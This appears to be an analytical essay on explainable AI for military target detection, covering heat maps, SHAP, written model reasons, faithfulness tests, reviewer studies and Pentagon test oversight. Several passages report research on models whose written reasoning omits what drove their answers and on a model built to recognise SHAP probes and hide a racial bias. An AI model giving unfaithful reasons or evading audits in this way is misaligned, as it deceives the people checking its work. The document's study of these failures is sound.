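*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, divides the sequence from detection to damage assessment into 28 functions and considers eight AI methods for each. It scores every method −1, 0 or +1 on four criteria: the type of output, the type of training data, how much explanation people need, and the number of inputs. Only four simple methods made the final list: two forms of regression, which calculate a result from a weighted sum; clustering, which groups similar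 cases; and association, which finds if-then rules. The list does not include neural networks, the basis of modern image detectors.

An article from the Modern War Institute calls this analysis empirical and concludes that opaque systems are "a liability rather than an asset", because commanders must be able to justify an attack legally. But Johnson and colleagues describe their scoring as subjective and didn't test any method on images. In their example of confirming that a weapon has hit, clustering scored 4 and neural networks scored −1. Without the explanation criterion, clustering would still have won by 3 to 0.

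The comparison may be a reasonable guide to ranking threats or estimating the time available. It can't show that an army could replace its image detectors with clustering, which can group similar pictures but can't identify which group contains tanks. The legal conclusion is also too strong, because the duty to verify a target falls on people and doesn't require a particular kind of model, although an opaque model may make the duty harder to meet.

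### Heat maps and SHAP scores

Most image detectors are opaque, so most explanations in use are post-hoc. Some heat maps, like the one for the whaling boat, are made by hiding parts of the picture. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel, or each area of the network's internal representation, changed slightly. These methods are faster because they don't require hundreds of altered pictures.

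A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's output, but not what the model detected in them. In Rudin's example, a dog picture's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. The officer in the whaling boat example recognised a harpoon in the coloured area, but the model might have classified it as a gun or responded to the shape of the bow, and the map would look much the same either way.

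SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a score among the parts of the input by a rule from game theory. Suppose a detector's score for "tank" is 0.1 when the software hides both the turret and the shadow beside it. The score is 0.5 with only the turret visible, 0.3 with only the shadow and 0.9 with both. Uncovering the turret adds 0.4 if it is done first and 0.6 if it is done second, so the turret's SHAP score is the average, 0.5. Uncovering the shadow adds 0.2 if it is done first and 0.4 if it is done second, so its SHAP score is 0.3. The two SHAP scores add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

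This rule divides the score fairly between the two parts, but the result depends on what the software puts in place of a hidden part. A grey square, a blur and a patch of sand can give different results, and the detector's training pictures may not have included anything like a vehicle with a grey square on it. The number of combinations of hidden and visible parts also grows quickly. A picture with 20 parts has more than a million, so the software tries only a sample.

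Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, combined SHAP with a detector for military objects in aerial images. They call the system Digital Shield and intend it for use in Saudi Arabia. It searches video at 35 frames per second and calculates an explanation only when it finds a high-priority object such as a tank or an aircraft, when its confidence is within an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or when the operator asks for one.

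Digital Shield scored 92.3 on a standard measure that combines false alarms and missed objects. Two older detectors scored 88.7 and 83.4, but Al-Omari and colleagues had tuned only their own detector. SHAP describes the detector's output without changing it, so it did not contribute to Digital Shield's score. The detector is as opaque as it was without SHAP, although Al-Omari and colleagues call the whole system interpretable.

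Al-Omari and colleagues suggest that an operator could use the explanation to see that the detector has mistaken a shadow in the desert for a lorry. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the explanations or their effect on operators, and left both for later work. The rules for when to show an explanation also do not cover every error. If the detector labels a civilian lorry as a military truck with 90 percent confidence, and trucks are not on the high-priority list, no explanation appears unless the operator is already suspicious. The detector was less accurate on civilians than on any other type of object except trenches.

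### Written reasons

A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, can write its reasons in a sentence: "This is probably a tank, because it has tracks, a turret and a long gun." A sentence is easier to understand than a coloured patch on a heat map, and it can mention things a heat map can't show, such as a vehicle's lack of markings or an unusually wide gap between two parked vehicles.

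The sentence is another output of the model, though, and may not describe how the model chose the label. The model may have recognised the tank from the sand around it and then written what people usually write about tanks. It can also mention a gun that isn't in the picture. Asking for reasons before the label allows them to influence the label, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

Experiments with text show that a language model's stated reasons can often omit what influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and produced plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for two models that write out their reasoning at length. When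 the models used a hint, it appeared in the written reasoning 25 percent of the time for one model and 39 percent for the other. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and neither experiment used images, so the rates may be quite different for a current model that analyzes drone images.

A written reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's calculation. If the text mentions a turret, the analyst can look for one in the picture. Finding it is evidence that the vehicle is a tank, whatever made the model choose that label. But this doesn't help the analyst judge whether to trust the model on the next picture.

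### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can look sensible without matching what the model computed, so researchers test its faithfulness by changing the picture or the model and checking whether the explanation and the output change as they should.

In a deletion test, the software hides the pixels that a heat map marks as most important. If the heat map is right, the model's score should fall more than when the same number of random pixels are hidden. But the score might also fall because the damaged picture is unlike the images the model was trained on. To rule this out, in 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the supposedly important pixels from all the images and retrained the model. If those pixels had mattered, the new model should have been much less accurate. For several widely used heat map methods, removing those pixels reduced accuracy no more than removing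 random ones, although two methods that averaged many noisy heat maps did clearly better.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. A faithful heat map should then change completely. Some methods passed this test, but others produced nearly the same picture as before. These methods had mostly traced the object's outlines, which look convincing to a person whether or not the model uses them.

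Passing this test is necessary, but it shows only that a heat map depends on the model, not that the map would reveal a particular mistake. In 2022, Adebayo and another team tested whether explanations reveal such mistakes by training models to rely on a false clue. The explanations were poor at revealing clues that the user did not already know to look for, especially ones without a clear location, such as a blurred background. A detector could easily learn similar clues, such as haze, camera type or season, if most of its pictures of enemy vehicles came from one campaign.

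Developers can also hide a bias on purpose. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can recognise the artificial inputs that SHAP and a similar method use to probe it. Their model used race to make decisions about real people but not on the artificial inputs, so the explanations often pointed to irrelevant features. An army that buys a detector would be unwise to accept SHAP scores as proof that it works as the seller claims.

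Interpretable models need these tests too. A prototype network must show the user which part of the picture matched, normally with a heat map. Schlinge and colleagues tested these maps by drawing a box around the highlighted area and adding faint noise outside it. If the map covered everything that mattered, the match should have barely changed. The results were mixed for all the networks. The maps were most accurate for PIPNet and less reliable for ProtoPool, whose best matches sometimes moved to another part of the picture.

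Experimenting directly on the detector can be more informative than any explanation of a single picture. Shaya's test with blanked-out vehicles was one such experiment. Engineers can do something similar with a finished detector by editing test images to paint over the vehicle, change the background or remove the gun, then counting how often the label changes. This takes more work than generating a heat map, but it tests the detector on many images and can give an error rate.

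### True reasons for an outdated conclusion

Suppose a concept model correctly labels a former barracks and lists its reasons: a perimeter wall, a guard post, a parade ground and four long buildings. All these features are present, their weights are sensible, and the model passes every test of faithfulness. But the soldiers left years ago, and families may live there now. The listed features describe what the site looks like and perhaps why someone built it, but not who is inside today.

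A better explanation of the same image can't show who is using a building. Newer images might show laundry, children or private cars, and several weeks of video might show who comes and goes. A model could use these signs as features, but some are ambiguous, since soldiers also hang out laundry, and a roof hides most of what happens inside. Intercepted messages or a phone call to someone nearby may be the only way to find out.

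A list of features can make human review worse if it mixes what a building looks like with what people do there. A model that outputs "barracks, 0.94" combines the two. One that outputs "built as barracks, 0.94" and "soldiers present, no recent evidence" separates them, so the reviewer knows to check whether soldiers are there now.

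## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A faithful explanation shows what the detector relied on, but the reviewer still has to notice that something is wrong. An explanation may lead a reviewer to understand the model better, trust it more, or reject more of its wrong answers. Only the last of these stops false alarms from getting through, but many studies measure understanding or trust instead.

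### Understanding and trust

Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its answers. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied an image classifier's decisions and then predicted later ones. Some saw heat maps of what had influenced the classifier, some saw maps that only marked eye-catching parts of the picture, and others saw no explanation. Participants who saw the maps of eye-catching parts made worse predictions than those who saw no maps.

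People can also understand a model well and still miss its mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Participants who could see a short, readable calculation predicted the model's output better. But participants who saw the model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

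Explanations can increase trust in a model whether or not it is reliable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.5 percent. The clinicians also saw how confident the AI was, but they trusted its low-confidence diagnoses as much as its high-confidence ones. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 41 people judged a faulty model. They were 9.8 times more likely to trust it if they saw a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same.

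### Tests with military and satellite images

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) reports the closest military experiment, which concerned naval mines. Operators classified sonar images with different levels of help, from none to a classifier's answer with a heat map. The heat maps slowed the operators and did not improve their classifications, although half of the operators thought the maps had some use. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, from the same project, measured correct classifications, false alarms and time, and reached the same conclusion.

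A heat map may add little when a harmless object resembles a target. If a rock looks like a mine, for example, the map will probably highlight the rock, which the operator is already looking at.

The Israeli targeting experiments tested a different kind of explanation. Participants in the second experiment saw three points of source data for each proposed strike, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's post on the experiments. Source data can be more useful than a heat map because a reviewer can compare it with other intelligence. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that the explanations reduced aversion to the software and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations.

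However, in the result Shereshevsky describes, more detail closed the gap in approvals between software and human sources, which doesn't show whether participants caught more errors. The change is an improvement if participants had been rejecting good recommendations, but it would mean more wrongful strikes if many of the recommendations were wrong.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), about 70 people classified satellite images. Some received descriptions of how the AI behaved on particular kinds of image. These descriptions are closer to a briefing than to an explanation of a single answer. They made no significant difference. People were right about 90 percent of the time without the AI, and the AI was less accurate than they were, so they had little to gain. In another of the study's tasks, descriptions helped people do better than either they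 or the AI did alone.

None of these studies shows how often an imagery analyst who is given an explanation rejects a detector's false alarms. *From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project at Tilburg University, will test more directly whether explanations of a military object detector help people or make them rely too much on the detector as its reliability changes.

### Doctors with right and wrong advice

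Medical studies have measured this more directly. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. Most had training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written reason added and 20 with both added.

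Across all the images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written reason were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. A wrong suggestion could come with mostly true statements, just as a detector might label a crane lorry a rocket launcher but correctly list its large cab and many wheels. When the written explanation for a wrong suggestion was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than if they had seen no explanation.

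A similar effect would substantially change the results of the worked example. If persuasive text raised the share of false candidates that a careful reviewer accepts from 10 to 20 percent, 99 false candidates would pass instead of 49.5, and the share of approved candidates that are real would fall from 63 to 46 percent. Targeting staff may react differently from doctors reading X-rays, so these figures only indicate how large the effect could be.

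A poor heat map could help participants reject a wrong suggestion, but it could also make them doubt a right one. When the map's quality didn't match the suggestion's correctness, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. When it did match, a map and a written reason together made them 6.3 points more accurate. A reviewer can't know in advance which situation applies.

The participants preferred the written reasons, even though these led them to accept more wrong answers. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although Kayser and colleagues had used the same classifier for both. An army that chose the type of explanation its analysts liked best could easily choose the most persuasive one. Written reasons also raised the average time per image from 36 to 43 seconds, which would add a little over an hour for 585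 candidates.

Explanations may also fail to reveal a consistent bias. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) argues that a working system needs "a signal, available without labels, that a particular prediction is probably wrong". A heat map can provide that signal only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong.

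*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. These counts don't give a reliable average effect, because they weight small and large studies equally and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

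Explanations can help reviewers, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Some other positive results are weak. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when they used heat maps, but they were reading the same scans for the second time.

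### Prototypes compared with heat maps

An interpretable model should give the reviewer more faithful reasons than a heat map added to an opaque model, but few studies have tested whether such reasons help people catch errors. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype network for ultrasound images. Ten clinicians used it to estimate how far a pregnancy had progressed, judging 65 images in each of the study's three stages.

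| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and its prototypes | 14.3 days |

The last improvement was not statistically significant. Some clinicians improved with the prototypes and others got worse. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who they would be. Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model.

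With only ten clinicians, the study could have missed a modest benefit. They all completed the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change. The model's average error was just 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by following it more closely. A targeting reviewer, however, has to depart from a detector's output when it is wrong.

In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared heat maps and prototype explanations in experiments with nearly 1,000 people, partly using pictures of birds. Both kinds of explanation led people to believe wrong predictions, and neither helped them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The prototype models' measures of similarity between image parts also differed from people's judgments. The participants were mostly ordinary people looking at unfamiliar birds, so trained analysts might do better. But so far there is little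 evidence that an interpretable model helps its users catch mistakes.

### Experts doing their own work

Differences between participants may explain some of the conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI that helps people analyse data. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not.

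In five of the studies that found automation bias, paid online workers did tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others had experts do unfamiliar work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three studies gave experts tasks from their own field and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on their own kind of work.

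Ziadeh and Knoche think motivation is a large part of the reason. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so it makes sense for them to accept the AI's answer. A doctor who cares about the result has more reason to check that answer, and also knows what a mistake looks like. The survey can't separate the effects of motivation and knowledge. In many of the studies that found bias, participants also had to make predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a finding in an image.

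The survey's counts are approximate because it lists one study twice among the nine and its three groups add up to ten. The pattern still fits other evidence. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft less often than the public did, and Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which expert clinicians were less likely than others to follow wrong advice.

An experienced analyst looking at familiar vehicles is therefore likely to resist a wrong explanation better than most people in these experiments. This advantage may shrink when the analyst moves to a region with unfamiliar vehicles, and a commander without training in image analysis may not have it. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that people who tire of searching images may look only at what the AI has highlighted. An analyst who does this could confirm the launch tubes and miss the family standing beside the lorry.

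### Human-AI teams

The best-known summary of research on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It found that whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worst in tasks that involved making decisions, and tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

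Most of those experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the gap may be out of date. Later work helps explain why explanations added so little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains useful information the person doesn't already have. It re-analysed an experiment in which people judged whether written reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing; they highlighted words that readers could already see and understand.

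*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. An army could avoid some of this effect by first testing which errors analysts tend to miss without explanations, then designing a display around those errors.

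The MASAI breast-screening trial has since shown that combining radiologists with AI can work well in practice. But it had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. It also didn't test whether the marks on the X-rays helped radiologists reject the AI's mistakes.

### When explanations make errors easier to catch

An explanation helps most when checking it takes less work than solving the problem again. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, people followed wrong answers less often if the explanation made the mistake easy to see. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference, since people could check the answer without them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) points out that both the AI and its explanations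 were simulated. Real explanations may not reveal mistakes as clearly.

If a heat map marks two supposed launch tubes on a lorry, the analyst can zoom in and see that they are a folded crane, without comparing the whole vehicle with reference pictures. A heat map that colours the entire lorry saves no work, because the analyst still has to identify the vehicle from the beginning.

For an explanation to help a reviewer catch a mistake, the mistake must also be visible in the image. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used an AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, but not how the AI had combined the lesions into a cancer stage. Similarly, highlighting an object lets an analyst check whether it is a gun, but doesn't help determine whether the vehicle carrying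 it is a lawful target.

Reviewers also need enough knowledge to recognise a bad explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. These explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In one experiment on architectural styles, people who had read incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked alone.

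Explanations are most likely to persuade people of a wrong label when they sound fluent and list true details that fit several labels. For example, wheels, a cab and a long object on the back fit both a crane lorry and a rocket launcher. A better display would show the most likely alternative and a feature that distinguishes the two, such as the open ends of launch tubes. If the image is too blurred to show that feature, the display should indicate this, and the analyst should look for another image. Nobody seems to have tested such a display on targeting staff.

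Time limits can cancel the benefits of explanations, because a reviewer with 72 seconds may have time to read an explanation but not to check it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to both reassuring explanations and time pressure.

### Finding faults before and after use

The case for interpretable models also rests on their uses outside live review. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design AI systems and investigate their failures. Soldiers need to predict when a system will work, which they can learn through training without knowing why it behaves as it does. Wood compares working with these systems to working with animals in combat. Explanations could also do harm by making operators think that the system needs less care.

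This argument, like London's defence of well-tested opaque models, is less convincing when an army moves somewhere new. Even then, engineers can find many of a system's mistakes more easily than reviewers can, because they can examine thousands of images, spend days on a suspicious pattern and edit images to test it.

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps of many images and discovered that a classifier recognised some horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Someone reviewing the horse pictures one at a time would have approved the labels, because they were correct. A detector that recognises enemy vehicles by the haze around them could pass live review in the same way until it labelled civilian vehicles on a hazy road as enemy ones.

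Fixing one such fault can prevent many mistakes. In the worked example, lowering the detector's false-alarm rate from 5 to 4 percent would remove 99 false candidates before review and save more than eight hours of checking.

After a wrongful strike, investigators can run the original image through the same version of the model. If it was a concept model, they can see, for example, that it gave "gun" a score of 0.9, and test whether the label changes without that score. With an opaque model, they can edit the image or make new heat maps, but different methods may give different answers. They also need the explanation the reviewer saw, because it may have influenced the approval even if it was misleading, and a language model might write a different one if asked again.

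Once investigators know what caused a false label, they can search for other candidate targets with the same fault. If the cause was a vehicle's folded crane, they can check past strikes for similar vehicles and suspend any matching candidates that still await approval. This search requires the army to keep the images, model versions, settings and displayed explanations.

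## Testing the reviewer and the model together

An army could adopt blind second reviews, abstention and well-designed explanations and still not know how many false candidates its reviewers approve. Engineers usually test a detector by running it on stored images with known labels and counting how many it gets right. Reviewers take no part in this test, so it can't measure how many false candidates they would approve.

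Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*. They took 1,066 photographs of armoured vehicles from a public collection, labelled Western vehicles "friend" and Warsaw Pact vehicles "foe", and retrained eight ready-made image networks to tell them apart. Accuracy on the final test images ranged from 59 to 91 percent. All eight scores are consistent with a test set of 32 images. If that was its size, the best network got 29 right, and its true accuracy could plausibly be from 75 to 98 percent. Parrish and colleagues consider the networks too inaccurate for many combat situations, and would want at least 95 percent accuracy where troops must positively identify an enemy.

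Even a score of 95 percent would be little evidence about human review. The pictures were all of armoured vehicles, so the test didn't measure whether the networks could reject civilian vehicles such as tractors. Sorting vehicles by origin also treats every Soviet-designed tank as an enemy, although both sides in Ukraine use them. Since nobody made a decision with the networks' help, the test can't show whether a reviewer would have caught their mistakes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns more generally that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

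An army needs to know how often the detector and everyone who reviews its candidates together pass a false candidate at the pace of a real operation. The review formula can estimate this from separate error rates, but those rates change when people and software work together.

In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and a person or an AI decides whether it is clear and which way to go. They kept the technical performance constant and changed only how the person and the AI shared the work. In one version the person had to approve the AI's classifications, and in another the AI could override the person's. This change alone significantly affected the results. Mixed teams did not always score between the person alone and the AI alone, so testers can't estimate a team's performance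 by averaging the two. Enlarging the map also greatly changed how well some arrangements did compared with others.

The people in this study were simulated too, and followed simple rules, such as trusting the AI a little more after each correct answer and less after hitting a mine. The study is therefore a good reason to test real teams, but its results can't be used to predict how those teams will perform.

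### Designing the test

The participants should be the trained analysts, legal advisers and commanders who will review targets in the field, using the software they will have there. Candidate targets should arrive at a wartime pace for a full shift, because a reviewer who is careful in the first hour may be less careful by the seventh.

Testers would mix real targets with several kinds of false candidate. Some should be mistakes the detector has actually made, such as a crane lorry labelled as a rocket launcher. Others should be correctly labelled but not lawful targets. Some images should come from terrain new to both the detector and the reviewers.

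Tests involving outdated records take more preparation, because they are fair only if participants have a way to discover the truth. For the former barracks, testers could have someone play a drone operator who sends a new image on request. A participant who approves the strike without requesting an image fails. In another version, no drone is available, and the right answer is to hold the candidate.

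The testers also have to know what every image actually shows. They can photograph their own vehicles and buildings on a training ground, or use old cases that later evidence has settled. Old cases are more realistic, but they leave out the mistakes that nobody discovered, which may be the hardest to catch.

The results for reviewers working with the detector mean little without two comparisons. In one, people review the same images in the same total time without boxes or labels. In the other, every candidate above the detector's threshold passes automatically. If reviewers with the detector pass fewer false candidates than the detector alone but more than people alone, the review is useful, but the software is also leading people into mistakes. That may still be acceptable if the software finds many more real targets. Participants may remember images, so each person should see an image only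 once, and testers should vary which images appear with the detector's labels from person to person.

### What to measure

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many wrong recommendations a team accepts, which is the result that matters. Suppose two teams each review 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations. The first accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 90 of the wrong ones. The second accepts 90 of the right ones and rejects 70 of the wrong ones. Both are 80 percent accurate, but the first team accepts 10 wrong recommendations and the second accepts 30.

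| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong recommendations rejected | How many false alarms the review removes |
| Share of right recommendations accepted | How many real targets the review loses |
| Decision time for right and wrong recommendations | Whether reviewers slow down when something is wrong |
| Unmarked objects and civilians found | Whether reviewers still search outside the detector's boxes |
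| Candidates waiting at the end of the shift | Whether the team can keep up without cutting corners |

Testers should report the spread of decision times as well as the average. If a reviewer makes nine decisions in five seconds each and spends just over 11 minutes on a tenth, the average is 72 seconds.

### How many errors testers must plant

Suppose testers plant n false candidates and the team rejects them all. The team may still miss some in future. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

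(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A perfect score on 30 planted errors shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10 percent. Showing that it is probably below 1 percent takes a perfect score on about 300.

That number is enough only if the team catches every planted error. If the team misses one, testers need about 473 planted errors to support the same claim, and if it misses two, they need about 628. A team that accepted 10 percent of false candidates, like the careful reviewer in the worked example, would miss about 30 of 300 planted errors. The testers could then say that its true miss rate is probably between 7 and 14 percent.

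The cases are rarely independent. If 30 reviewers each see ten planted errors, a careless reviewer may miss several of them. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of cases per reviewer and r is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 158 independent ones, and if the reviewers catch every error, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent. Showing the same ten images to all 30 reviewers would be worse, since it would show little about how reviewers handle other images.

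The share of false candidates also has to be realistic. In the worked example, 85 percent of candidates are false before review, so a test with 300 false ones needs about 353 candidates, or 29 hours of work at five minutes each. At a late approval gate where one candidate in 50 is false, the same test would need 15,000 candidates and 1,250 hours. Testers could save time by planting more false candidates, but the officers might then become more suspicious than they are in real work.

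### Why rare combinations remain untested

A team may do well on average but badly in one situation, such as judging outdated records at night in an unfamiliar city. Five kinds of error, four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two workloads make 120 combinations. Testing each combination with 300 planted errors would take 36,000 errors and 3,000 hours of review.

Combinatorial testing can reduce the work by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. This is an efficient way to look for faults, but so few tests can't measure a miss rate, and they may not trigger a fault that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

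Testers also can't vary a condition they haven't thought of. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) imagines drones that mistake civilians in traditional clothing for targets because of a pattern on the fabric. The testers had included local clothing, but not the particular viewing angle at which the fault appears.

Testing can miss such a fault even if it would occur often in war. If the fault affects one candidate in 10,000, a test with 1,000 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of including a case. A system that processes 5,000 candidates a day would encounter one about every other day.

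### What official guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output and developers update the models often. It advises test teams to examine how well people's trust matches the system's reliability and how people and machines work together.

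The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers tests under operational conditions, requires testers to evaluate the model together with its users. This includes testing whether users can predict what the model will do and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also use a separate set of test data that the developers never see, with examples unlike the training data.

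These requirements are sensible, but the manual doesn't set a pass mark for the team or a minimum number of planted errors. A program could use ten examples or a thousand to test whether users notice unexpected behaviour. The manual also excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover the language models that now answer analysts' questions in the Maven Smart System. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its own measures of human-machine teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

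Armies have published very little from tests of this kind. The sonar and Israeli targeting experiments come closest, but neither followed a whole targeting team through a wartime queue. No army appears to have published how often its teams approve false candidates with a system in use.

### What weapons reviews add

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In the United States' own version, as Parrish and colleagues summarise it, reviewers ask whether the weapon is meant to cause needless injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned class. A detector could pass this review even if tired analysts approve a third of its false alarms.

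It is also disputed whether decision-support software counts as either a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", both of which the article covers. If it is neither, the duty to review may not apply to it. Kwik assumes that the duty does apply, but finds the timing of reviews inadequate. Many states that conduct reviews do so once, shortly before adopting a weapon. Others review a weapon at each stage of development, and again if they modify it. Neither approach would catch the fault in the imaginary drones, because the drones didn't change. The fault was there from the start, and the army only learned of it later.

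### Changes in the offices that oversee testing

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025).

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted 89 authorised civilian positions at the test office before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the programs no longer overseen had been cancelled or merged. But remaining staff told the auditors that they each had more programs, or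 had programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Those staff have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer check.

The office that promotes responsible use of AI is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*). Since August 2025, the Pentagon's AI chief has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

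The pressure to move quickly has grown. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, which probably include much of the manual. The June presidential memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI but assigns no office or money to ensure it.

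Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers, but argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators will avoid a system whose weaknesses haven't been identified. Some will, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that others will trust it too much. Thirty days is long enough for a basic test with 300 planted errors if the images, participants and testers are ready in advance, but much too short to test 120 combinations.

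### Monitoring after deployment

Some faults will appear only in use, so an army has to keep measuring a system's performance after deployment. The Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan for each system and timely detection of changes in the incoming data. Testers must also support ways to restore an earlier version if problems appear.

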